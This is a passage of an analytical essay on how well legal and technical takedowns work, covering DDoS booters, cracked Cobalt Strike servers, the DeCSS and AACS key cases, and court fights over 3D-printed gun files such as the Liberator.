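Prosecution might have longer-lasting effects by frightening people who are still free. Police charged or arrested seven alleged operators during the first wave, and 23 of the 48 seized booters never came back. One operator wrote that the income was risky and that more police action was coming. On Hack Forums, fewer people claimed afterward that booters were legal or that the police ignored them. Police rarely prosecute customers, preferring to warn them because they believe most are minors.

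From December 2017 to June 2018 Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, but the difference disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Warnings like these suit teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of a game, but they would presumably do little to deter a ransomware gang, whose members know they are breaking the law.

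### Cutting off Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a tool for people who are already inside a network. Companies hire testers to behave like intruders, and the testers install Beacon, a program that contacts a control server for instructions, on the company's computers. Real intruders need the same functions, so they altered older versions of the software to work without a license and used these cracked copies to steal data and spread ransomware.

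In 2021 attackers with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike hijacked more than 80 percent of the computer system of Ireland's public health service, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations. This doesn't establish that Cobalt Strike was used in every attack, and the same gangs could have carried out some of them without it.

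A patch could not solve the problem, because Cobalt Strike did not depend on one flaw in the victim's computer. Attackers often got in by tricking an employee with an email, then installed Beacon. Fortra, which has owned Cobalt Strike since 2020, made newer versions harder to crack, but this did not affect the copies criminals already had. The company also sent copyright notices to sites where people shared the files. In TechTarget's *Pursuing strategic partnerships to tackle Cobalt Strike abuse*, Bob Erdman of Fortra compares this to whack-a-mole, because two Telegram channels would close and three Twitter feeds would appear.

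On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare organizations share security information, to disrupt the control servers and domain names behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They had filed a civil suit, which was faster than a criminal case and did not require them to know who the criminals were. Their case rested partly on copyright, since the criminals had copied and altered code belonging to Fortra and Microsoft. Health-ISAC supplied evidence of the harm to hospitals.

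When one of the partners finds a Cobalt Strike server on the internet, Fortra can tell whether it belongs to a legitimate tester because Fortra knows who its customers are. If the server doesn't belong to one, the partners notify the company hosting it and keep checking until it goes offline. They can also take over a domain name and direct its traffic to their own machine, which is called sinkholing. An infected computer that contacts that domain then gets no orders from the criminals.

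Disabling the server protects the victim even though Beacon may still be on the computer and the criminal still has the cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. The criminal can set up another server, but has to pay for it and may have lost control of the computers that were connecting to the first one. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC expected the court order to strain criminals' resources without stopping them.

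Police joined in on a larger scale with Operation Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency. In the last week of June 2024, police and companies acted against 690 internet addresses running illicit copies of Cobalt Strike, at 129 providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86 percent) were offline. The agency had prepared for more than two and a half years, so the operation's long-term value depends a lot on how quickly criminals could replace the servers. The published results do not cover what happened after that week.

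### Testing the 80 percent figure

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike seen online had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It also reported seizing more than 200 domains and cutting the average time from finding a server to taking it offline to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

"Copies" is misleading here. Erdman told TechTarget that the 80 percent refers to the systems Fortra and its partners can observe each day. A criminal who keeps the software on a laptop while looking for a new host is not counted. Faster removal also lowers the daily count, even if criminals set up just as many servers. If they start 70 servers a week and each stays up for three weeks, about 210 are online on an average day. If each stays up for only one week, the count falls to about 70. That would still be a gain, because each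 server would have less time to do damage, but it would not mean that two-thirds of the criminals had given up.

Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, so it benefits from showing that it has the abuse under control. It gave a percentage without the underlying counts, so outsiders cannot check the result directly. Independent figures also suggest a decline, though they differ on its size.

- Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024), from an organization that tracks malicious servers, reports a 41 percent fall in misuse of Cobalt Strike. The Morpheus week came at the very end of this period, so it cannot have caused most of the fall. The notices that had been going out since 2023 may have.
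- Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections from 2024 to 2025. Its count includes servers with legitimate uses, and the security company had also expanded its tracking, so this is compatible with a larger fall in criminal use.
- Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, found Beacon in more than a quarter of its cases in 2021 and in only 2 percent in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

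The Mandiant figure is the most persuasive of these because it concerns actual intrusions and does not depend on how long a server stays up. But it starts two years before the court order, so some of the decline may have come earlier, as defenders got better at spotting Beacon or attackers changed their habits. The order and the takedowns probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

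### Where the criminals went

Fortra's Erdman described some displacement, saying that as the partners acted against Cobalt Strike, they saw more of similar tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2025* reports big increases for two of these, Sliver and Havoc. A year later Sliver had risen another 58 percent and overtaken Cobalt Strike, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026).

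Sliver is free and open source, so the methods that worked against Cobalt Strike are harder to use against it. Its license lets anyone copy it, so a copyright claim can't rest on a copy being unlicensed, and no seller has a list of paying customers to help tell testers from criminals. Police can still seize a Sliver server that someone is using for a crime, but they have to establish the crime without relying on whether the software was licensed.

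There is also little sign that criminals run fewer servers overall. Spamhaus counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30 percent fewer than in the previous six months. But Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025* (2026) reports that the number had risen by 26 percent in the first half of 2025 and by another 24 percent in the second. These percentages imply about 13,700 servers in the second half of 2024, slightly fewer than in the first half of 2026. The totals cover many kinds of malware, so they cannot show what former Cobalt Strike users did.

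Displacement to Sliver accounts for only part of the change in intruders' tools. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) lists a program for downloading other malware as the most common malware in the company's 2025 cases, followed by the Akira ransomware. Some intruders use no special tools, only the administration software they find on the victim's network.

Switching tools still takes effort. The National Crime Agency noted that Cobalt Strike came with training guides and videos, which made it attractive to criminals with little skill. Those criminals would probably find it harder to switch than an experienced gang would. To learn how much harm the takedowns prevented, researchers would need more than accurate server counts. They would have to follow the criminals who lost servers and compare their later attacks with those of similar criminals whose hosts ignored the notices.

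### Servers that others can see and switch off

Server disruption works only if the misuse depends on a server that others can identify and shut down. Cobalt Strike met this condition fairly well because Beacon needed a control server, Fortra and its partners could recognize many of those servers from outside, and most hosting companies cooperated. Erdman said the remaining servers were concentrated in a few countries and hosting companies that were slow to act or felt able to ignore the notices. Criminals can also hide a server behind a service such as Cloudflare, which relays traffic between a website and its visitors, or run it on somebody else's hacked machine.

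Mirai's operators needed servers too, and Antonakakis and colleagues saw 484 of them issuing attack commands. But in mid-September 2016 the original botnet switched from fixed internet addresses to domain names, which let its operator move to a new server without losing the infected devices. After the release, anyone else could start a botnet with the same design. Defenders had to keep finding new servers, and each seizure affected only the devices that one operator controlled. They would have had no servers to seize if the program had run entirely on the user's own computer, as an AI model can.

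## DeCSS and the orders against DVD decryption code

DeCSS ran entirely on the user's computer, so the film studios could not disable it by shutting down a server. They had expected to revoke any leaked key, but DVD encryption was too weak for that to help. They then sued people who posted the program and won court orders, but the orders did not clear DeCSS from the internet. The law behind the orders did help the studios keep DVD-copying products out of shops.

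### How CSS locked a disc

Digital copies do not get worse with each generation as videotape copies do, so the studios would not release films on DVD until they had protection against copying. In 1996 they adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted each film, scrambling it so that only a device with the right key, a secret number, could unscramble it.

CSS used several layers of keys, as the computer scientist David Touretzky explains in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001). Title keys encrypted the film files, and a disc key encrypted the title keys. The disc held 409 encrypted copies of its disc key, each made with a different player key. A licensed DVD player contained a few of these player keys. It used one to recover the disc key, used the disc key to recover the title keys, and used the title keys to decrypt the film.

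Manufacturers got player keys from a licensing body, later the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA). They paid a modest fee and promised to keep the keys secret and not to build machines that could copy a disc.

Different products had different player keys, so if one leaked, the studios could revoke it by no longer using it on future discs. A program that relied on the leaked key could not decrypt those discs. Owners of the product the key came from would also lose access to new films unless the manufacturer supplied a new key. The leaked key would still decrypt discs already sold.

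### A careless player and a weak cipher

In the fall of 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old in Norway, and two people he knew only by online pseudonyms took apart a licensed software player called XingDVD. Licensees were supposed to disguise their keys, but Xing had forgotten to, according to Wired articles reprinted in Widescreen Review's *Norwegian 15-Year-Old Breaks The DVD CSS Piracy Protection* (1999). The three used what they found to write DeCSS, a tiny Windows program that saved an unencrypted copy of a film to the hard drive. Johansen said he wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time.

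The studios stopped using Xing's key on new discs, but this made little difference. Each disc held its disc key encrypted separately with each of the 409 player keys, so anyone who had recovered one disc key could use it to check guesses at the other player keys. Johansen's group found more than 170 of them before losing interest.

The guessing was practical because CSS keys were only 40 bits long, which allows 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (1999), by the programmer Frank Stevenson, showed that the cipher (the encryption method) was much weaker than even its short keys suggest. Stevenson's attack could recover a disc key in about 2²⁵ steps, or 34 million, roughly 33,000 times fewer than trying every key. It took less than 18 seconds on a home computer of the time and needed no player key. By 2001, according to Touretzky, newer copying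 programs also worked without player keys, so the studios could not disable them by revoking keys.

A stronger cipher would have delayed the break but probably not prevented it. *DVD Encryption Broken* (Schneier, 1999) points out that a software player has to hold a key and decrypt the film on a machine the user controls. A skilled user can capture the key or the decrypted film, then write a program that lets everyone else do the same.

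### Letters, lawsuits and mirrors

The Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), the studios' trade group, learned of DeCSS in October 1999 and began sending letters to website operators and internet providers demanding its removal. The letters led to the removal of a considerable share of the known copies, according to Judge Lewis Kaplan's February 2000 opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. But hundreds of sites started posting the program late that year, and some refused to take it down.

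In late December DVD CCA sued in California, claiming that DeCSS revealed its trade secrets. The group asked for an immediate order, but the judge refused the same day. Supporters of DeCSS then hurried to spread it as widely as they could before a court stopped them. One announced a contest to distribute the most copies, with DVDs as prizes.

The studios brought their own case in New York on January 14, 2000, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that forbids offering the public a tool designed mainly to get around the protection on copyrighted works. The defendants were Shawn Reimerdes, Roman Kazan and Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. On January 20 Judge Kaplan ordered them to stop posting DeCSS while the case was pending, and the California court issued a similar order the next day. Reimerdes and Kazan settled that spring. Corley removed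 the program from the magazine's website, 2600.com, but called on readers to put up mirrors (copies on other sites) and linked to them.

The court filings contain several counts of how far DeCSS had spread.

- Between January 20 and early April 2000, Corley added 313 links to 2600.com, according to the studios' lawyers, Gold, Hart and Baumgarten (2000), in *Reply Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Cross-Motion*.
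- By mid-May about 60 percent of the sites that had posted or linked to DeCSS had stopped. This estimate came from the studios' head of anti-piracy, whose testimony Gold, Baumgarten and colleagues cite in *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief Concerning Remedy and Defendants' First Amendment Defense*.
- By July Corley's list had grown to nearly 500 links.
- At the trial that month Andrew Appel, an expert for the defense, said that he had looked at 100 to 200 sites and that only 20 to 30 percent of them offered the program.
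- In September 2001 Touretzky, also helping the defense, checked 28 sites from a Google search and found 15 with copies of css-auth, a similar program for Linux.

These figures can be reconciled. The 60 percent figure excludes new sites, so the letters could have been effective even while Corley's list kept growing. Appel's search included pages that only mentioned DeCSS, while Touretzky searched for an exact file name. Google identified 399 of Touretzky's results as distinct pages. If copies were as common on those pages as on the 28 sites he visited, more than 200 had one. The real number may be lower because most of the 28 came from the top of the results, but even 50 working copies would have been enough for anyone who wanted one.

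### The futility argument

Corley's lawyers argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. In his August 2000 opinion after the trial, Kaplan admitted that this possibility had troubled him, but he rejected the argument.

Kaplan rejected the argument that an injunction would be futile mainly because accepting it would reward the wrong conduct. Anyone who expected an injunction could persuade other people to post the file, then argue that stopping one defendant was pointless. Corley had encouraged this kind of copying. Kaplan also thought that an injunction should deal with the defendant before the court. He reasoned that someone who threatens to burn a pasture can't defend himself by pointing to a wildfire already heading toward it. Corley's site had many visitors, and on any day one of them might get DeCSS for the first time. Kaplan also hoped that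 the ruling would deter others.

The point about incentives is sound however many copies exist. The point about new users is weaker, because the order prevented very little if somebody who could not get DeCSS from 2600.com could find it elsewhere in seconds. But Kaplan did not have to estimate how much harm the order would prevent, because the law required only a threat of harm. The ruling is therefore a serious legal answer to the futility argument, but it is not evidence that the order worked.

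The final order prohibited Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The studios could already sue American sites that hosted the program, so Kaplan expected the linking ban to matter mostly for foreign sites that American courts might not be able to reach. To avoid scaring people out of ordinary linking, he required clear and convincing evidence that those responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was illegal, and kept the link in order to spread it.

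The appeals court upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Both courts accepted that computer code can be speech, but held the government could restrict DeCSS because of what it did when someone ran it.

### California and Norway

The spread of DeCSS was a better defense in California, because a trade secret loses its protection once it is generally known. Andrew Bunner, one of the people DVD CCA had sued for posting the program, appealed the January 2000 order. An appeals court threw the order out in 2001 on free-speech grounds. In 2003 the California Supreme Court disagreed. It ruled that such an order could be constitutional if it protected a genuine trade secret, and sent the case back.

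In February 2004 the appeals court ruled for Bunner again, although DVD CCA had already moved to drop the case. The court found that DeCSS had spread so fast, and to so many interested people, that DVD CCA had not shown that CSS was still a secret when the judge issued the order. The people who rushed to copy DeCSS had helped to defeat the trade-secret claim, and Kaplan had worried about this kind of incentive to spread the code.

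Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with breaking into data he had no right to access. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, reasoning that he was entitled to access films on DVDs he had bought. A higher court acquitted him again that December, and the prosecutors did not appeal further.

By then the New York orders were the main remaining legal victory in the campaign against people who had posted DeCSS. They bound only the three defendants and anyone working with them.

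### What the studios still controlled

The studios had much more success against companies. A business that sells DVD players or copying software has an address, customers and money to lose. Player manufacturers also need a CSS license, so licensing remained a way to control them after the leak.

In 2008 RealNetworks, the parent company of Xing, began selling RealDVD, a $30 program that saved DVDs to a hard drive. RealNetworks had a CSS license, and RealDVD kept its copies encrypted so that buyers could not easily share them. The studios sued, and a court halted sales within days. In August 2009 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal court in San Francisco found that RealDVD probably violated both the license and the DMCA, and barred its sale until a trial. RealNetworks settled the following year, giving up the product and paying $4.5 million toward the studios' legal costs.

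Free programs that removed the encryption altogether had been available for ten years by then, so anyone willing to look for one could already do more than RealDVD allowed. But many people who would never search foreign websites for such a program would press a copy button on a product from a shop, and the studios prevented that product from reaching them. Similarly, the inconvenience of having their usual sites blocked led some British pirates to pay for films.

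In 1999 Schneier predicted that legal threats would confine DVD decryption to hackers' websites and keep it out of free software such as Linux. He was partly right. Major Linux distributors left decryption code out of their standard packages for years, so users had to find and install it themselves. But by 2001 groups at two European universities had published free players that could decrypt DVDs.

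### DVD sales and copying

Kaplan wrote that proving the studios' actual losses would be difficult and perhaps virtually impossible. The trial evidence was thin. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a particular film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet. Their expert's assistant found a stranger in a chat room who swapped *The Matrix* for *Sleepless in Seattle*, an exchange that took about six hours. An MPAA investigator downloaded between five and ten films that came from DVDs.

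Advertisements for decrypted films first appeared in large numbers in late 1999, just after DeCSS was released, and Kaplan gave this timing some weight. It suggests that DeCSS contributed to piracy. Other programs could already capture a film while a licensed player was showing it, but Kaplan found DeCSS better than any of them. Sharing films also depended on fast connections and on software that could shrink a file of more than 4 gigabytes to fit on an ordinary CD. Both were becoming more common, so DeCSS cannot account for all of the growth in piracy.

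Sales figures do not settle the question either. In early 2000 DVD sales exceeded a million discs a week, according to Kaplan, and annual sales in the United States grew to about $16 billion by the middle of the decade. DeCSS did not destroy the DVD business. But people were replacing their videotapes and buying their first DVD players, which would have raised sales even if piracy was costing the studios money. Nobody knows how many discs the studios would have sold if CSS had not been broken. Nor does the growth show that the court orders worked, because the program remained easy to find throughout.

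The availability of DeCSS is also an unreliable measure of piracy, because after one person has decrypted a film, everyone else can copy the result without the program. Keeping DeCSS away from most people could therefore reduce home copying of rented or borrowed discs, but it would do little about films on the internet, which need only a few skilled suppliers. A better test would compare DVD sales and copying between places where the program was easy to get and places where it was not. Nobody seems to have done this, and by 2001 there may have been nowhere left where the program was hard to get.

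### AACS and the key that spread in 2007

HD DVD and Blu-ray, the high-definition successors to DVD, went on sale in 2006 with a protection system designed to cope with leaked keys. The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) used 128-bit keys, which are too long to guess. It also gave each hardware player its own set of keys, whereas CSS had given the same keys to every player of a model, as the security consultancy ISE (2005) explained. The licensing authority could therefore stop one hacked player from playing future discs without affecting others of the same model.

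Attackers got around the longer keys by extracting them from players. In February 2007 a hacker using the name Arnezami published what AACS called a processing key. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explained that this key could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on the market because of a quirk in how the authority had chosen its keys. Without that quirk, the key should have been of limited use.

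In April the authority began demanding that websites remove the key. This was even less likely to work than trying to remove DeCSS, because the key was a number that fit on one line. The demands made the key famous, and on May 1 users of the news site Digg posted it so many times that the site gave up deleting it.

The authority could also revoke the leaked keys, which worked, but slowly. Makers of software players had to issue new versions, and Fox News reported that Corel warned its customers they could not play high-definition discs until they installed a free update. The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due in shops on May 22, about three months after the first player key leaked. CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes much of the delay to the license agreements, which entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice. Customers who got the discs a few days early confirmed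 that the old keys did not work on them.

On May 17, five days before the discs were due in shops, an Antiguan company called SlySoft updated its copying program to copy them. SlySoft had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the authority had revoked the others. The authority could identify that player by examining SlySoft's program, but would then have to give another 90 days' notice.

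CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) had argued a month earlier that revocation would achieve little if attackers could replace a key within a few weeks, and guessed that they would need about three. Suppose each revocation takes 90 days from the leak and finding a new key takes another 21. Copiers would then be unable to decrypt new discs for 21 days in every 111, or about 19 percent of the time. Once they found a key, it would also open the discs released during the gap. A three-week delay might still be worth something to a studio, since films sell best when they are new. But an attacker with a spare key, as SlySoft had, can eliminate the delay.

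The authority could have shortened the notice period, though CITP estimated that making and shipping new discs would still take at least several weeks. Giving each machine its own keys also did not fully solve the problem, because a hacker who extracts the keys from one machine can probably use the same method on others of the same model. The authority must then either keep revoking individual machines or cut off every customer who bought that model.

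AACS could revoke keys only because people who wanted new films had to get new discs, and the authority could change which keys worked on each batch. Revocation did not affect discs already sold, which Arnezami's key could still decrypt, or films already copied.

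## The 2013 order against the Liberator gun files

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit, published files for a 3D-printed pistol. The US government had no equivalent to the Blu-ray licensing authority's option of changing the keys on future discs, so it told the group to take the files down. The group did so almost at once, but copies stayed online elsewhere. More than a decade of lawsuits followed, and no federal court has yet decided whether the Constitution protects such files as speech.

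### Four days online

Cody Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, co-founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make gun control technologically irrelevant. The group began by posting files for gun parts. On May 5, 2013, it added files for the Liberator, a largely plastic single-shot pistol. Anyone in the world could download the files for free.

Forbes reported that people had downloaded the Liberator files 100,000 times in two days. The figure came from Defense Distributed, which had an interest in a large number, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked it. It also doesn't show how many people downloaded the files or how many guns they printed. Motherboard saw no sign that anyone was printing the gun. Suitable printers were expensive, and Memmott, in *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark*, put the price of one at $8,000.

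The State Department sent its letter on May 8. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* (McKeever, 2013) reports that the letter covered the Liberator and nine other files. By the next day the group had taken its site offline. Wilson promised to clear the group's own servers but said removing the files from all public access might be "an impossible standard".

Within days the files were on The Pirate Bay. Prindle (2013), in *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*, counted well over 2,000 seeds there, which are computers offering a complete copy to others. The ABA Journal's *State Dept. tells Texas law student to take down Web blueprints* noted at the time that American authorities had no control over copies on foreign sites.

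### Why posting a file counted as exporting arms

The State Department relied on the Arms Export Control Act, a 1976 law that lets the government control weapons exports. The department's list of controlled weapons included ordinary pistols, and its regulations also covered "technical data", which includes the information needed to design or make a listed weapon. The rules treated disclosing technical data to a foreigner as an export, even if it happened inside the United States. Foreigners can visit a public website, so the department reasoned that posting a gun file required its approval in advance.

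The State Department's letter was more tentative than most of the news coverage. *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, quotes the letter as saying the group "may have released" controlled data. The group was to remove the files while it applied for a decision on them. The majority called this a request. Judge Jones, who dissented, thought the group had no practical choice, because violations can bring fines of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. According to Jones, the department had never enforced these controls against anyone for posting files online in nearly forty years.

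The regulations exempted information that was already in the public domain, such as the contents of published books. But the department held that people needed its approval before putting technical data there. The department took nearly two years to rule on the group's files, although its regulations set a target of 45 days. It cleared some and refused most.

Most critics worried that Americans who could not pass a background check would print guns at home, and export control was poorly suited to preventing that. Federal law let Americans make guns for their own use, and the Fifth Circuit said sharing the files only with US citizens would unquestionably have been legal. The letter kept the files from Americans only because a website open to them was also open to foreigners.

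### A temporary harm and a permanent one

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department. They argued that requiring approval was a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, and asked the court to let them post files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

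The plaintiffs said it was absurd to keep the Liberator off their site when The Pirate Bay still had it. Eric Corley had made much the same argument about DeCSS. But Defense Distributed also wanted to post files that it had never released, including some for milling a metal rifle part. If the court allowed this and the group later lost the case, those files would stay online "essentially forever", whereas refusing would only delay publication if the group later won.

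This is a good answer to the futility argument. Because a release can't be undone, an order is nearly useless against files that have already spread, but that is also the best reason to enforce it against other files before they spread.

The majority's comparison left out how likely each side was to win, however. Let *p* be the probability that the publisher has a right to publish. Then

expected cost of refusing permission = *p* × harm from the delay

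expected cost of granting it = (1 − *p*) × permanent harm from the new files.

If *p* is 90 percent, refusing is the better choice only when the permanent harm is more than nine times the harm from the delay. The majority declined to consider the group's chances, and Jones objected that this distorted the whole comparison. The majority also called the delay temporary, though the group had been unable to publish for over three years by then, and the case went on for almost two more.

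### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

In July 2018 the federal government settled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting publication, reported that the government had granted Defense Distributed a license and changed the rules to let it publish. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on free-speech grounds. The government's own lawyers apparently put *p* above one half.

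Several states sued to stop the change, and on July 31 a federal judge in Seattle blocked it. In their federal claim, which was procedural, the states argued that the State Department had not justified reversing its position. EFF complained that the judge had ordered the files off the internet without considering the First Amendment.

In January 2020 the federal government tried again, issuing rules that moved most civilian firearms and their technical data from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, which is generally looser. Commerce would still require a license to post online any file ready to feed into a printer or milling machine to make a gun. Attorneys general from 21 states sued, and another judge blocked the transfer of the gun files to Commerce.

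In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the states that had sued. *Information Warfare* (2026), from the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, explains that the court found Congress had barred judges from reviewing the decision. The files then moved to Commerce's control, but anyone who wanted to post print-ready gun files for the whole world still needed a federal license.

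### New Jersey's law and the test for code

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws unless it stopped publishing gun files for use by New Jersey residents. The group had taken the files off its site by July 31, the day of the Seattle order. From August to November it mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards.

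That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files, by any means, to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now turns away people in New Jersey who don't have a federal firearms license and anyone outside the United States.

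The group's challenge to the law moved between courts in Texas and New Jersey for years. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighboring states, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The court rejected the idea that all computer code is speech. The DeCSS courts had treated that program as speech and still allowed the restriction. The Third Circuit requires publishers to show first that the restricted use of their code communicates ideas. If the code is purely functional, the First Amendment doesn't apply, and the government doesn't have to justify the restriction under it.

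Judges are to decide which side of the line a piece of code falls on by considering

- what kind of code it is, such as source code, which people can read, or object code, which is meant for machines;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, which might be one programmer with another or a person with a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what it communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed had argued that its files were protected because they were information. The court compared code to aeronautical charts, which contain a great deal of information but have been treated by other courts as tools, like a compass. It also borrowed a law professor's observation that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, though the Constitution does not protect doing so.

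The test is sensible, but it will be hard to apply to gun files. An engineer might send a design to a colleague for criticism, and a website might send the same design to a customer who prints it without looking at it. The engineer has a much better claim to be communicating an idea. But a public website usually doesn't know why a visitor wants a file, so its owner can't easily tell in advance how a court would treat the download.

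The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the Liberator files are speech, because the group's complaint listed many file formats without explaining which of them could program a printer or what ideas they expressed. The trial judge had invited the group to add details, and it declined.

Both sides have described the ruling in ways that suit them. The title of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) overstates the result, since the court found only that this complaint had not established a constitutional barrier. Everytown, a gun-control group, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. In Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026), Wilson called the decision "a purposeful evasion of the question." His criticism is hard to accept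 because he was a plaintiff and had turned down the chance to supply the missing facts.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey waived its right to respond, that the justices requested a response anyway, and that the state filed one on November 25. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. Even if they do hear it, they might not rule on the speech question, because Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) opens with a disagreement between the two appeals courts over where the case belongs.

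### California's suit against Gatalog

California has sued publishers that, it says, do not screen anyone. The state's attorney general and San Francisco's city attorney filed the case on February 6, 2026, against the Gatalog Foundation, a company called CTRLPew and three men connected with them. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of offering files for more than 150 designs of guns and illegal accessories. An analyst in the attorney general's office downloaded files from a California internet address in June 2024, March 2025 and January 2026. State investigators then used one of the files to make a working handgun.

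Since 2023 California has prohibited giving such files to people without a manufacturing license. Another law, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids promoting or facilitating the unlawful manufacture of guns. The state also relies on its unfair-competition law, and it seeks a permanent injunction and civil penalties. Its claims are allegations, and CTRLPew contests the state's right to make them. CTRLPew filed its own suit five days later, arguing that its guides and design files are protected speech.

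The complaint also quotes Gatalog's aim that its finished files should "live forever", so that a complete stranger who finds them can use them successfully. If California wins, it may be able to stop these defendants from releasing new designs and improving old ones. It would have much less power over copies that other people have already saved, and the defendants seem to have planned for that.

### Censorship, friction and prosecution

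Supporters can defend these laws even if a court cannot erase a file. Everytown worries that anyone can get a file without a background or age check, and it points out that children as young as 14 have made guns this way. A teenager who finds nothing on the obvious websites may well give up, as some British film pirates did. A ban on distribution also lets a state act against a publisher before anyone has committed a crime with a printed gun. Delaware and Washington have also passed laws on printed guns, and New York was considering a bill in April 2026.

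In 2018, EFF objected mainly to the power that the export rules gave officials. The State Department could refuse a license whenever it thought refusal "advisable", with no binding deadline and no appeal to a court. The department enforced the rules against Defense Distributed while others were publishing similar designs, which made EFF suspect that Wilson's politics were part of the reason. EFF warned that officials could use the same power against people who explain how to treat tear-gas injuries or who publish AI technology.

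EFF also argued that courts should generally not forbid someone from publishing what is readily available elsewhere. NRA-ILA adds that sharing instructions is speech, whereas building a gun is conduct, which California already regulates. Both groups cite a 1990s case in which a professor challenged export controls on encryption code. The case is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling in the professor's favor and the case ended without a replacement ruling.

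EFF's objection about unchecked power is more convincing than its argument that the files were already available. The objection applies much less to New Jersey's law, though, because the legislature wrote down what it was banning and a prosecutor would have to prove each case to a jury. The availability argument does not cover unreleased files, as the Fifth Circuit pointed out.

### What the order achieved

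Defense Distributed's compliance is the clearest result. It took down its files within about a day in 2013 and again in 2018. As of the Fifth Circuit's ruling in 2016, it had posted no new files since the letter, so the order delayed at least one publisher's unreleased work for years. But the order worked because Defense Distributed had a public founder and wanted to stay within the law. Wilson had even obtained a federal license to manufacture firearms before releasing the Liberator. An anonymous publisher abroad would have had much less reason to obey.

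The order failed to make the Liberator unavailable. All the files Defense Distributed had removed were still on sites such as The Pirate Bay in 2016, and in 2018 EFF found gun designs in several places online, inside and outside the United States. Nobody seems to have measured how many people looked for the files after May 2013 and gave up, which would show whether the order hindered access enough to matter.

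The timing gives little support to the idea that the order backfired by making the files famous, as the demands to remove the AACS key did in 2007. The 100,000 downloads came in the two days after the release, before the takedown, and the pistol was already in the news. McKeever wrote that the publicity inspired numerous imitators, but some of them would surely have appeared without the State Department's letter. Jones mentioned "hundreds of thousands" of downloads in 2016, but we can't tell from that total how many came after the letter. Daily counts from The Pirate Bay and the other mirrors might have settled the question, but none seem to have been published.

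The letter may also have encouraged private companies to avoid the group. In July 2013 JPMorgan Chase closed a bank account belonging to Wilson's file-hosting site, and PayPal suspended the group's account. But companies had started avoiding the group months before the letter. A crowdfunding site suspended Wilson's campaign in August 2012, and a printer manufacturer took back its machine that October.

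## From the Liberator to the FGC-9

The Liberator, the pistol whose files the State Department told Defense Distributed to take offline in 2013, fired one shot at a time and tended to break apart. In 2020 a network of mostly anonymous enthusiasts published files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine (a short rifle) that fires pistol ammunition and has no parts that Europe regulates. Police have since found printed guns on almost every continent, but in few of the published cases did anyone fire one.

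### What each kind of printed gun needs

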